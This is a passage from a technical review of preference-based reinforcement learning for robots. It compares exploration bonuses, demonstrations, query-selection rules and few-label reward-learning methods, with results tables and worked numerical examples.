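If the preference density is 0.6 in two places, and the visit densities are 0.2 and 1.2, the ratios of preference density to visit density are 3 and 0.5, which encourages the agent to visit the first place. Ni and colleagues rescale the ratio to lie between 0 and 1 and add it to the predicted reward with a decaying weight, as in RUNE. In the door lock task, SENIOR's exploration had concentrated around the lock by 200,000 steps, while RUNE's had not.

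SENIOR was tested on six robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. It was added both to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting critic agrees with the labels. All methods used PEBBLE's pre-training. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | At 500,000 steps | At 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
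| PEBBLE with RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

Both base methods performed better with SENIOR after 500,000 steps than any method without it did after a million. The lead over plain PEBBLE grew from 28 points to 33, so SENIOR did more than speed up early learning. RUNE's average gain was much smaller, and on the door lock task it lowered PEBBLE's final success rate from 82% to 54%.

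The query budgets partly explain why PEBBLE did so poorly here. Ni and colleagues allowed 250 queries on four of the tasks and 1,000 on the other two. On window close, PEBBLE succeeded 60% of the time with their 250 queries, while Liang and colleagues reported 94% with 1,000. SENIOR also has its own rule for choosing queries, which favours clips with clear and different movements, so the table doesn't show how much the exploration bonus achieves by itself. SENIOR still beat plain MRN with either the bonus or the rule removed, but it learned fastest with both. The bonus also depends on the first labels, and it could hold the agent back if these favour clips far from the goal.

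### Planning with a learned model

The method of Nabail and colleagues, UBP2, does without an exploration phase and starts with no data at all. As it practises, the agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It uses this model to simulate sequences of actions before it moves. Each sequence receives the score

score = Σ γ^t ( r + λ₁σ_r + λ₂σ_d ) + γ^H ( q + λ₃σ_q )

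where the sum runs over the H steps of the plan and γ is the discount factor. The predicted reward at each step is r, and q is the predicted return after the plan ends. The three σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the later return, and the method adjusts their weights, the λs, during training. A sequence can therefore score well because it looks good or because its outcome would be informative. With RUNE, the agent has to come across an uncertain state before the bonus can draw it back, whereas a planner can head for one that it has only predicted.

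For every real step, the planner simulates 512 sequences in each of six rounds, using the best 64 from each round to guide the next. It then performs only the first action of its final plan and starts again. With plans seven steps long, this takes about 21,500 simulated steps for each real one, which makes sense only if real steps are hard to collect.

Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with RUNE and MRN on ten robot-arm tasks, with 10 to 15 runs per task and budgets of 500 to 10,000 queries. Their main score averages the success rate over a million training steps, so it resembles the area under the learning curve, and early success raises it. They also removed parts of UBP2 to see which ones mattered.

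| Method | Average success over training |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without uncertainty about later return | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing queries | 69.3% |
| Without any of these four | 62.6% |
| MRN | 61.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

Planning with a learned model made little difference by itself, because the version with all four parts removed was only 1.8 points ahead of RUNE. Most of UBP2's advantage came from seeking out uncertainty and choosing queries well. Uncertainty about the dynamics mattered much more than uncertainty about the reward, the only kind RUNE uses. The tests with parts removed had only five runs each, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

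The advantage also varied widely by task. UBP2 averaged 77.7% success on drawer open against RUNE's 35.9%, but the two were nearly level on sweep into, at 36.4% and 35.5%, and RUNE was slightly ahead on pressing a coffee machine's button. When the agents learned from camera images, RUNE and MRN did better than UBP2 on the running cheetah. Nabail and colleagues also chose the plan length separately for each task, and on sweep into, lengthening the plans from 7 steps to 11 cut average success from 36.4% to 15.0%. Their averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so an occasional complete failure would not show up in them.

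### Paying with practice or with demonstrations

Exploration can save the teacher work without requiring much more practice from the robot. PEBBLE's pre-training takes 10,000 steps, which is 1% of a million-step run, or a little over eight minutes on a robot that acts twenty times a second. The bonuses used later in training add no separate phase, and if they wasted practice, the agents would fall behind on curves plotted against environment steps. SENIOR was well ahead at 500,000 steps with the same number of queries, so exploration did not require extra practice in that experiment.

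Some other methods reduce the number of queries by having the agent practise more. *DAPPER* (2025) trains a new policy from scratch every time the reward model changes, so that the teacher sees more varied clips. It needed fewer queries than earlier methods on a simulated legged robot, but the agent has to repeat its practice after each update. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) trains a dynamics model before the first query and uses it to simulate the clips that the teacher compares, so the queries need no environment steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics model may need a lot of data. They suggest sharing the model among several users who want different behaviour from the same robot, though the first user would still have to wait for the data to be collected.

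A step count also doesn't measure what happens during the steps. An agent that seeks unfamiliar states will find some by falling over or hitting things, so eight minutes of exploration could damage a physical robot more than eight minutes of ordinary walking.

Demonstrations can also spare an agent from starting with random behavior. Ibarz and colleagues recorded a person playing each of nine Atari games and first trained the agent to imitate the recordings. This training pushed the predicted value of the person's action above that of every other action by a set margin. The agent then played by itself, an annotator compared clips of its play, and the agent continued training on a reward learned from the comparisons. The recordings stayed in the replay buffer throughout.

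The full schedule had 6,800 labels, mostly from a scripted teacher, and the other schedules had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. Each result is an average of three runs, scored after 50 million steps. Demonstrations helped greatly in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations and 1,100 labels worked better than 6,800 labels alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough to improve results significantly.

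Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they hurt performance in Enduro because the person played relatively badly. Recordings can also supply preference labels without more human labeling. If we assume that the person always plays better than the agent does after imitation training alone, a program can pair clips from each and mark the person's as preferred. These extra labels helped in the games that are hard to explore, but hurt in Breakout, where the recorded play was poor.

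Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed for a given level of performance. They measure that time in labels, which leaves out the time spent recording demonstrations, but including it would probably change the result little. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), the source of their imitation method, the recordings last between 5,574 and 75,472 steps per game, or 6 to 85 minutes of play at about fifteen steps a second. Halving the full labelling schedule saves 3,400 labels, or roughly three to five hours of judging clips.

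These results cover only the number of labels and the final score, so they don't show how much sooner the agents became good. None of the experiments compares demonstrations with PEBBLE's pre-training on the same task. The choice between them will often depend on whether anyone can perform the task. Many people can play Q\*bert, but few could control a quadruped's twelve actuators well enough to demonstrate walking.

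## Choosing which behaviours to compare

After 100,000 steps of practice, the walker's replay buffer holds about 95,000 overlapping clips of fifty steps each, which makes 4.5 billion possible pairs. The teacher will compare perhaps a thousand of them. Exploration and demonstrations make the buffer more varied, but the system still needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show the teacher.

The answer to a query may make the reward model more accurate across all the behaviour in the buffer, or it may improve the agent's current policy. Suppose the walker has learned to stay upright and shuffles forward with short steps. Comparing two falls from early training might correct a large error in the reward model, but the agent rarely falls any more, so its behaviour would hardly change. Comparing a short step with a slightly longer one might improve the walk immediately, even if it corrects a smaller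 error.

### What an answer is worth

In principle, a query is worth whatever its answer adds to the agent's eventual performance. Decision theory calls this the expected value of information. Write D for the labels collected so far and J(π) for the return of policy π under the teacher's reward, which the agent doesn't know. For a query q with possible answers y,

EVOI(q) = Σ P(y | q, D) · max_π E[ J(π) | D, q, y ] − max_π E[ J(π) | D ]

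The sum is the return the agent can expect if it chooses its policy after hearing the answer. The subtracted term is the return it can expect if it chooses without asking.

For example, suppose the agent can either run or walk. If the teacher cares mostly about speed, running scores 800 and walking 600. If the teacher cares mostly about stability, running scores 400 and walking 700. The agent considers the two cases equally likely, so running averages 600 and walking averages 650, and without more information it should walk. A query that reveals which quality the teacher cares about more would let the agent run in the first case and walk in the second. Its average score would then be 750 instead of 650, so the query is worth 100. A query about how much the teacher dislikes backward falls is worth nothing if walking is the best choice whatever the answer, even though it would improve the reward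 model.

Christiano and colleagues say that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, but they leave this to future work. The maximisation over policies makes this value hard to compute. To value one pair of clips, a program would have to refit the reward model for each possible answer and then train a new policy on each refitted model. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, choosing a single query would take 2,000 training runs. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues also describe the search for optimal queries as computationally intractable, and they compare several rules that need less computation.

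### Uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage selection

Uniform selection picks pairs at random. It costs nothing to compute and is the baseline that any other rule has to beat.

Disagreement selection uses several reward models trained on the same teacher's answers. Christiano and colleagues train three, each on a different random resample of the labels. They draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, have each model predict the probability that the teacher prefers clip A, and keep the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance. RUNE also uses disagreement, but to steer the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour rather than to choose what the teacher sees.

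Entropy selection needs only one reward model. It favours pairs for which the predicted probability p is closest to 0.5, where the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

The two rules can rank the same pairs differently. In the invented example below, three reward models predict the probability that the teacher prefers clip A. For the pair of gaits, model 1 gives A a total reward 2 points higher than B, model 2 gives them equal totals, and model 3 gives B a total 2 points higher than A.

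| Pair of clips | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Entropy (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different gaits | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 1.00 |
| Two almost identical steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A walk and a fall | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.47 |

Disagreement selection clearly picks the two gaits. At least two of the three models must be substantially wrong about them, and the answer will help show which. Entropy selection can't separate the gaits from the almost identical steps, because model 2 predicts 0.5 for both. It may therefore use queries on pairs of equally good clips, which people also judge least reliably. Ni and colleagues' selection rule avoids this by choosing clips that are easy to tell apart.

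Choosing queries by disagreement can also miss the most useful ones, because three models trained on the same few labels can all make the same mistake, leaving zero variance between their predictions.

Coverage selection spreads queries across the candidate pairs to avoid near-duplicates in a batch, without using the reward model's predictions. Lee and colleagues represent each candidate pair as a point by joining the states of its two clips into one list of numbers. They then choose the set of pairs that minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen pair. They also test hybrid methods, in which they shortlist pairs the reward model is uncertain about and then choose a spread-out set from the shortlist.

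### A mixed record

Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement selection by replacing it with random selection. They used 700 scripted labels and five runs for each simulated robot, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. In some tasks, the agent did worse with disagreement selection than with random selection. They call disagreement selection a crude approximation to the ideal.

The results in *B-Pref* are more favourable. On the walking quadruped, with ten runs and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy selection both led to higher returns than uniform selection. Coverage selection did no better than uniform selection and took longer to compute.

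Lee and colleagues also counted how often each rule produced a tie. For this test, the scripted teacher called two clips equal if their totals differed by less than a tenth of what the agent currently earned over a clip of that length. Disagreement and entropy selection produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns. A tie can correct the reward model considerably. If the model predicts a preference for A with probability 0.88, the slope of the loss is −0.12 when the teacher picks A and 0.38 when the teacher declares a tie, so the correction from the tie is about three times as large.

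This comparison of rules covers only one robot, and its teacher never tires of judging near-ties. A person given many of them might answer carelessly or skip them. Still, if choosing by disagreement were simply a good rule or a bad one, this result would be hard to reconcile with the 2017 ablation.

### The case for query-policy misalignment

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice. They argue that a reward model trained on a hundred labels can't be accurate for every state and action, so the practical question is where it should be accurate.

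Hu and colleagues argue that the reward model should be accurate on the behaviour that the current policy produces, since the agent improves its policy by estimating how well that policy does. Yet off-policy methods draw their queries from a buffer of past experience, much of which came from older policies. Uniform selection is as likely to pick an old clip as a new one, and disagreement selection may favour old clips if the reward models disagree about behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Many of the teacher's answers then improve the reward model in states the agent no longer visits. Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment.

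They support the argument with a bound. Let ε be the average error of the reward model and α the average error of the critic in estimating the predicted return, both measured over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Then

average error in estimated true return ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for the way the critic adds up small reward errors over time. Errors on behaviour that the policy never produces don't appear in the formula at all.

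The proof requires that the distribution of visited states stays the same when the policy takes one more step, which is only roughly true for a robot that starts each episode standing still. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuition rather than a tight guarantee. More importantly, the bound only concerns how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. To improve, the agent must also judge actions it seldom takes, and accuracy on its usual behaviour may not be enough for that.

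### Eight labels on a flat plane

Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a simple task in which an agent starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the fastest route takes nine steps. The scripted teacher's true reward is the negative of the distance to the goal.

Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with eight labels in total, one per feedback session, and clips of five steps. The first query was random in every condition. After that, one agent selected queries uniformly, one by disagreement, and one from its most recent behaviour. They plotted the selected clips alongside the areas each policy was visiting at the time. Clips selected uniformly or by disagreement typically lay outside those areas, and the agent that used recent clips learned faster than the other two.

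The learned reward differed from the true reward. It penalised detours more strictly than distance to the goal does, which probably helped the agent find the straight path. A reward model can apparently train a policy well even if it matches the true reward poorly.

Eight labels are too few to say much about disagreement selection in general, since differences between the reward models may mostly reflect their random starting values. Hu and colleagues therefore also examined PEBBLE on three tasks, walker walking, walker running and cheetah running. They calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions recorded in each queried clip. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries and much higher for recent clips. Selecting recent clips, with no other change to PEBBLE, improved performance considerably on all three tasks. These results are stronger evidence than the navigation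 example, although the likelihood does not measure whether the policy would ever reach the states in the clips.

Misalignment can't explain every failure of disagreement selection. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods avoid the problem because they take their clips from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms in 2017, and disagreement selection still made some of their agents perform worse. The more likely cause in those cases is that the variance of three predictions is a poor measure of how useful an answer would be.

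### Asking about recent behaviour

Hu and colleagues' remedy, QPA, modifies PEBBLE so that the teacher compares only clips chosen at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Plain PEBBLE is set to use a query buffer of 100 trajectories. On tasks with 1,000-step episodes, QPA therefore usually draws clips from the last 10,000 steps, while PEBBLE draws them from up to the last 100,000. QPA also trains a single reward model, because it doesn't need an ensemble to measure disagreement.

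The second change is to draw half of each of the critic's training batches from the recent trajectories and half from the whole replay buffer, so that the critic learns about the behaviour the teacher has just judged. After 200,000 steps, uniform sampling would draw only about 5% of a batch from the last 10,000 steps, whereas this hybrid replay draws just over half. Once the labels run out, QPA returns to uniform sampling.

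Finally, QPA uses data augmentation to get more training data from each label. It cuts twenty pairs of 35- to 45-step snippets from each labelled pair of 50-step clips and gives every new pair the original label. A snippet may leave out the steps that decided the teacher's choice, but it keeps most of the clip.

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. They compared it with PEBBLE and with SURF, a version of PEBBLE in which the reward model labels extra pairs. Both baselines selected queries by disagreement. The table gives average final returns for locomotion and success rates for the arm.

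| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
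| Door unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task, and on the quadruped it led the reference agent for a time early in training. Several of the individual gaps are uncertain. On the walking quadruped, QPA finished 179 ahead of PEBBLE, but the standard deviation of each method's results was about 300. The arm results are also close, apart from SURF's. The consistency across tasks is more persuasive, because if QPA and PEBBLE were equally good, QPA would beat PEBBLE on all nine only about once in 500 attempts.

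QPA's lead over PEBBLE shrank as the number of labels grew. On the task of making a walker walk, PEBBLE finished at 205, 389 and 571 with 60, 100 and 150 labels, while QPA finished at 672, 803 and 862, so the lead fell from 467 to about 290. This fits the argument from scarcity, since a larger set of labels can cover the agent's current behaviour even if many are used elsewhere.

The table doesn't show how much of this came from choosing queries, because QPA also changes the replay and the reward model's training data. Hu and colleagues added the parts to PEBBLE one at a time. Selecting recent clips improved final performance, and they call combining it with hybrid replay indispensable to the method's success. Hybrid replay alone slightly improved performance on some tasks. Data augmentation usually helped.

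### How recent is recent enough

Hu and colleagues found that performance on the locomotion tasks declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent clips. A query about an older trajectory could direct the agent to a much better way of moving, if the trajectory happened to contain one. But the researchers argue that random draws from the whole buffer find high-reward clips only by luck, so most of those queries are wasted.

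The agent still needs to try different behaviours, and under QPA the teacher sees them soon after they happen. When Hu and colleagues removed soft actor-critic's bonus for keeping the policy varied, QPA did worse.

The best size for the recent buffer depends on the task. Hu and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. On the running quadruped, a buffer of 50 brought no improvement, which they attribute to the older behaviour it included. A buffer of 5 didn't always help much either, perhaps because the clips were too similar for a comparison to be informative. For the arm tasks, they used 30 or 60 trajectories instead of 10, so QPA requires some tuning.

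Narrow queries also create a problem because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two clips' totals. On the walker and the cheetah, feedback sessions are 20,000 steps, or twenty trajectories, apart, but the recent buffer holds only ten trajectories, so no query compares clips from different sessions. Suppose the teacher compares two crawls in one session and two walks in a later one. If a reward model gives the walks totals of 3 and 4, it fits the teacher's answers equally well whether it gives the crawls 1 and 2 or 5 and 6. The labels therefore don't establish that walking is better than crawling. In practice, the policy changes gradually and the network generalises between similar movements, which probably keeps totals comparable enough across sessions on these tasks. This could fail if the agent's behaviour changes abruptly.

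### Local guidance and early overfitting

In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept that outdated queries are a problem but argue that queries aligned with the current policy are not enough by themselves. Their method, PoLiCER, selects clips by how likely the current policy is to produce them instead of by their age, so an older clip can still qualify if the agent would behave the same way now.

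The objection is that queries confined to the current policy give guidance that is too local, so the reward model overfits to the early feedback and the critic overestimates how well the agent will do. Suppose the first labels all compare ways of shuffling, and the teacher prefers clips in which the robot leans further forward. The reward model may learn that leaning is good in general. It then predicts high rewards for leaning so far that the robot falls, and the critic adds up these errors over many steps. Later queries can correct the mistake, but a network that has overfitted to its first labels may be slow to change.

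PoLiCER resets the reward model and the associated critic from time to time, using the critic's outputs to decide what to reset. This clears away what the networks learned too firmly from the early labels, without asking the teacher for more labels. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms earlier methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

Resets can also make an agent lose its early progress, as Cheng and colleagues saw when PEBBLE reset its critic and many labels were wrong. The benefit of a reset therefore depends on whether the agent has already collected enough good labels to relearn from.

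Others have tried to widen the range of behaviour that the labels cover. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that how far the reward model can be trusted depends on how much behaviour the labelled clips cover, and that work on choosing queries neglects how little they cover. *PB²* (2025) describes a method that trains several policies at once and draws candidate clips from the recent trajectories of each. The clips are recent and varied, but the method requires training and running more than one policy.

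### Choosing by information gain

Bayesian methods return to the quality of the reward model, but measure uncertainty more carefully than a three-model ensemble can. They keep a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and choose the query whose answer should reveal most about them. If M models drawn from that distribution predict probabilities p₁ to p_M for the same pair, the information gain is

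gain = H( average of the p's ) − average of the H(p)'s

The subtraction removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the parameters were known. For the two almost identical steps in the earlier table, every model predicts 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the two different gaits, it is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits. Selecting by information gain therefore avoids comparisons whose answers are essentially random, which entropy selection favours.

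Information gain and variance can also rank pairs differently. For example, three models might give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that the teacher will pick A in one pair, and 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7 in another. The variance is higher for the first pair, at 0.027 against 0.019, but the information gain is higher for the second, at 0.14 bits against 0.08. In the second pair, an answer of B would practically rule out the two models that gave A a probability of 0.99. In the first, all three models give both answers a probability of at least 0.3, so either answer would do little to separate them.

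A distribution over a reward network's parameters is hard to maintain because of its size. A small network for the cheetah, with two layers of 64 units, has about 5,400 parameters, and a table of how uncertain each one is and how they vary together would have about 29 million entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this to 40,000 entries by allowing the parameters to vary in only 200 directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, finds these directions by training briefly on a small initial set of labels and recording which way the parameters move. It then updates the distribution after every new label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. Drawing another hundred reward models from the distribution takes little computation, whereas an ensemble requires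 training each one separately.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on twelve tasks that included locomotion, mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Each task had 60 queries and twelve runs. They scored each reward model by the probability it gave to a scripted teacher's answers on pairs held back from training. PreferenceEKF did as well as or better than four other ways of representing uncertainty, including a five-model ensemble, and trained about five times as fast as the ensemble.

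PreferenceEKF also did well with random queries, so part of that success did not come from choosing queries. A comparison of selection rules across all five methods gives clearer evidence about selection. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random selection for every method. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random selection for at least one method, which agrees more with the 2017 ablation than with the quadruped results in *B-Pref*.

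### Better predictions and better returns

Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards, with five runs per task. Averaged across the tasks, the policies reached similar returns whichever active method had produced the reward model, and these returns were equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. PreferenceEKF's better predictions of the teacher's answers did not lead to noticeably better behaviour.

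A reward model's predictions can improve without changing what the agent should do. Suppose the model gives clip A a total reward 1 higher than clip B's, and so predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability 0.73. If every reward doubles, the difference becomes 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. The new probabilities may match the teacher's answers much better, but the order of the clips and the best policy stay the same. A reward model can also predict nearly all held-out answers correctly and still mistakenly give a large reward to one unusual movement, which the agent then learns to repeat.

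Held-back pairs also measure accuracy over a whole collection of clips, most of which may be irrelevant to a good policy. *OPRIDE* (2026) raises the same problem when it describes disagreement selection as an inefficient way to determine the best policy from fixed recordings.

Zhou and Biyik's experiment can't show how much information gain would help an agent at the start of online training, because their agents learned offline from recordings that stayed the same however good the reward model was. In online training, a better early reward model would help the agent produce better behaviour, and the teacher's next comparisons would come from that behaviour. With 60 queries, the reward models in the experiment were also already good enough to train policies that performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, so a better model could have improved the policies only slightly.

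## Learning a reward from few labels

Even a good rule for choosing queries leaves the reward model with little data. In PEBBLE and most of the methods built on it, the reward model is a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. The connections between those layers alone have about 131,000 weights, while 100 labels provide at most 100 bits about how to set them. Many settings therefore reproduce all of the teacher's answers but assign different rewards to behaviour that the teacher hasn't seen. Suppose the teacher always preferred the clip in which the walker stood taller, and the taller walker always had a bent left knee. A model that rewards a bent left knee fits these labels as well as one that rewards standing tall. Fitting the training labels well but predicting new ones poorly is called overfitting.

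### From overconfident rewards to inflated values

The usual loss also makes an overfitted model overconfident. If the teacher prefers clip A, and Δ is the total reward predicted for A minus the total for B, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

The loss is 0.31 when the gap Δ is 1, 0.007 when Δ is 5, and 0.00005 when Δ is 10. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it further. If the labels included conflicting answers about similar clips, the gap would settle at a finite value, because widening it would fit some answers better and others worse. But a hundred labels contain few such conflicts, and a large network can separate almost every pair. Most implementations restrict each step's reward to between −1 and 1, so the gap between two 50-step clips can't exceed 100. That is a very loose limit, since a gap of 5 already gives a 99.3% predicted probability that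 the teacher prefers the higher-scoring clip.

The agent learns from the predicted rewards, not directly from these probabilities. The critic's training target combines the predicted reward with the critic's own estimate for the policy's next action. The policy favours actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose three actions are each worth 10 and the critic estimates them at 8, 10 and 12. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the third action, so the estimate of 12 enters the target for the previous state.

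This also happens with a true reward, but then the agent can correct the mistake by trying the action and receiving less than the critic predicted. Trying the action doesn't correct a mistake in the reward model. When the agent bends its left knee, the model gives it the same undeserved reward, and the critic's high estimate appears to be right. Only new labels, or a better way of learning from the old ones, can correct the reward model.

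### Training on the model's own answers

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) borrows a method from image recognition, in which a model trained on a few labelled pictures labels the rest itself. The replay buffer holds a practically unlimited supply of clips that no teacher has compared. SURF has the reward model predict which clip the teacher would prefer in some pairs of these clips. If the predicted probability for one clip exceeds a threshold, SURF adds the pair to the training data with a pseudo-label marking that clip as preferred. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for the rest, which correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 in predicted reward between the two clips. They drew ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

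A pseudo-label that just passes the 0.99 confidence threshold barely changes the model that produced it, because the slope of the loss is only 0.01. SURF makes these labels more useful through temporal cropping, which cuts a shorter snippet from each clip and which QPA later adopted. The snippets start at different random points in the two clips, but they must be equally long because the model compares total rewards. For an unlabelled pair, SURF computes the pseudo-label from the full clips and then trains on the cropped ones. If shifting the clips by a few steps changes the prediction, training corrects the inconsistency.

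Pseudo-labels can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. A model that rewards bent knees will predict with high confidence that the clip with the bent knee is preferred in many unlabelled pairs, and will then be trained on those predictions. The threshold removes uncertain predictions, but an overfitted model can be wrong with high confidence. One contradictory answer from the teacher would do much to correct this. Against a prediction of 0.99, the slope of its loss is 0.99, equal to the combined slope of 99 pseudo-labels at the threshold. But SURF chooses queries by disagreement, so the teacher rarely sees a pair on which all three reward models agree with high confidence.

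Some tests by Park and colleagues are consistent with this danger. On the walker, performance dropped slightly when each training batch had seven times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, instead of the usual four times as many. They suspect the reward model overfitted to the unlabelled data. Thresholds of 0.97 or more also worked better than 0.95, a common choice in image recognition.

With these settings, SURF helped considerably. Park and colleagues tested it on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each, and it beat PEBBLE on all of them with the same number of queries. On four of the arm tasks, it matched the reference agent. SURF needed 400 queries to learn to open a window, compared with the 2,500 used in PEBBLE's original experiments, although those experiments weren't designed to find the minimum needed. On the walker task with 100 queries, pseudo-labels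 made the agent learn faster and reach higher final performance, and cropping helped both with and without them. Adding random noise to the states instead of cropping made PEBBLE worse. Later papers report conflicting scores for SURF, sometimes below plain PEBBLE's.

### Learning how the robot moves

The accuracy of a pseudo-label depends on the reward model that produced it. But the replay buffer also records what happened after each action the robot took, and this information doesn't depend on the reward model. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) use this record to train most of the reward network before the teacher's answers come in.

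The network encodes the state and the action as separate lists of numbers, then combines them into one encoding of the pair. A single linear layer uses this combined encoding to predict the encoding of the next state. Training adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the encoding of the state that actually followed. This is self-supervised learning, since the right answers come from the data. The last layer is kept simple so that the combined encoding has to contain most of what the network learns about the robot's movements.

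The reward model uses the same combined encoding and adds another linear layer that outputs the reward. Two different leg movements that both tip the walker over should now have similar encodings, so a label for one also affects the reward for the other. If people judge behaviour by its outcomes, as Metcalf and colleagues suspect, this is the right kind of generalisation. With a budget of 50 queries, the teacher answers only five per session, but the network can learn from about 9,000 steps of exploration before the first session.

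Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the self-supervised task. The simpler one rewards similarity between the predicted and actual encodings. It has a degenerate solution: if the network gives every state the same encoding, the similarity is perfect and the network has learned nothing. This happened on the robot-arm tasks, where successive observations look much alike. The contrastive loss avoids it by making the network pick out the true next state from a set of others:

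loss = −log [ exp(c₁ / τ) / Σ exp(c_k / τ) ]

where c₁ is the similarity between the prediction and the true next state, the sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is 0.005. Such a small τ magnifies small differences. With two candidates whose similarities are 0.90 and 0.89, the probability of the first is exp 2 / (exp 2 + 1), or 0.88. If every state had the same encoding, all the candidates would be equally likely and the loss would be high.

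The table shows results for three locomotion tasks, averaged over ten runs. Each score is the agent's return divided by the reference agent's return at the same point in training, averaged over the whole run. Early learning therefore affects the score, and an agent that learns faster than the reference agent can score above 1.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Dynamics-aware, similarity loss | Dynamics-aware, contrastive loss |
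|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The results only partly support Metcalf and colleagues' statement that their method performs as well on these tasks with 50 labels as existing approaches do with 500. On the quadruped, the similarity version scored 0.65 with 50 labels, above PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500 but below the 1.10 that RUNE and MRN each reached with 500. On the walker, the better version scored 0.66 with 50 labels and PEBBLE scored 0.74 with 500, a difference small enough to be chance. On the cheetah, PEBBLE's lead was larger, 0.86 to 0.70. The comparison is more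 convincing when both methods get 50 labels, where the better dynamics-aware agent scored three times as high as PEBBLE on the walker and twice as high on the cheetah.

The paper gives two scores for the contrastive version on the quadruped with 50 labels, 0.31 in the main results and 0.83 in the appendix and abstract. The main results list 0.83 for MRN, so two columns may have been swapped.

Metcalf and colleagues had to change the reward network's architecture, so they checked whether this explained the gains by running PEBBLE with the new architecture but without the self-supervised task. On the walker with 500 labels, this scored 0.68, slightly below plain PEBBLE, so the architecture can't explain the improvement on that task. With 2,500 labels on the button press task, however, plain PEBBLE scored 0.37, the new architecture alone 0.58, and the full contrastive method 0.49. On sweep into,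 the scores were 0.15, 0.33 and 0.21. On these two arm tasks, the gain over PEBBLE may therefore come from the architecture, and the self-supervised task may reduce it.

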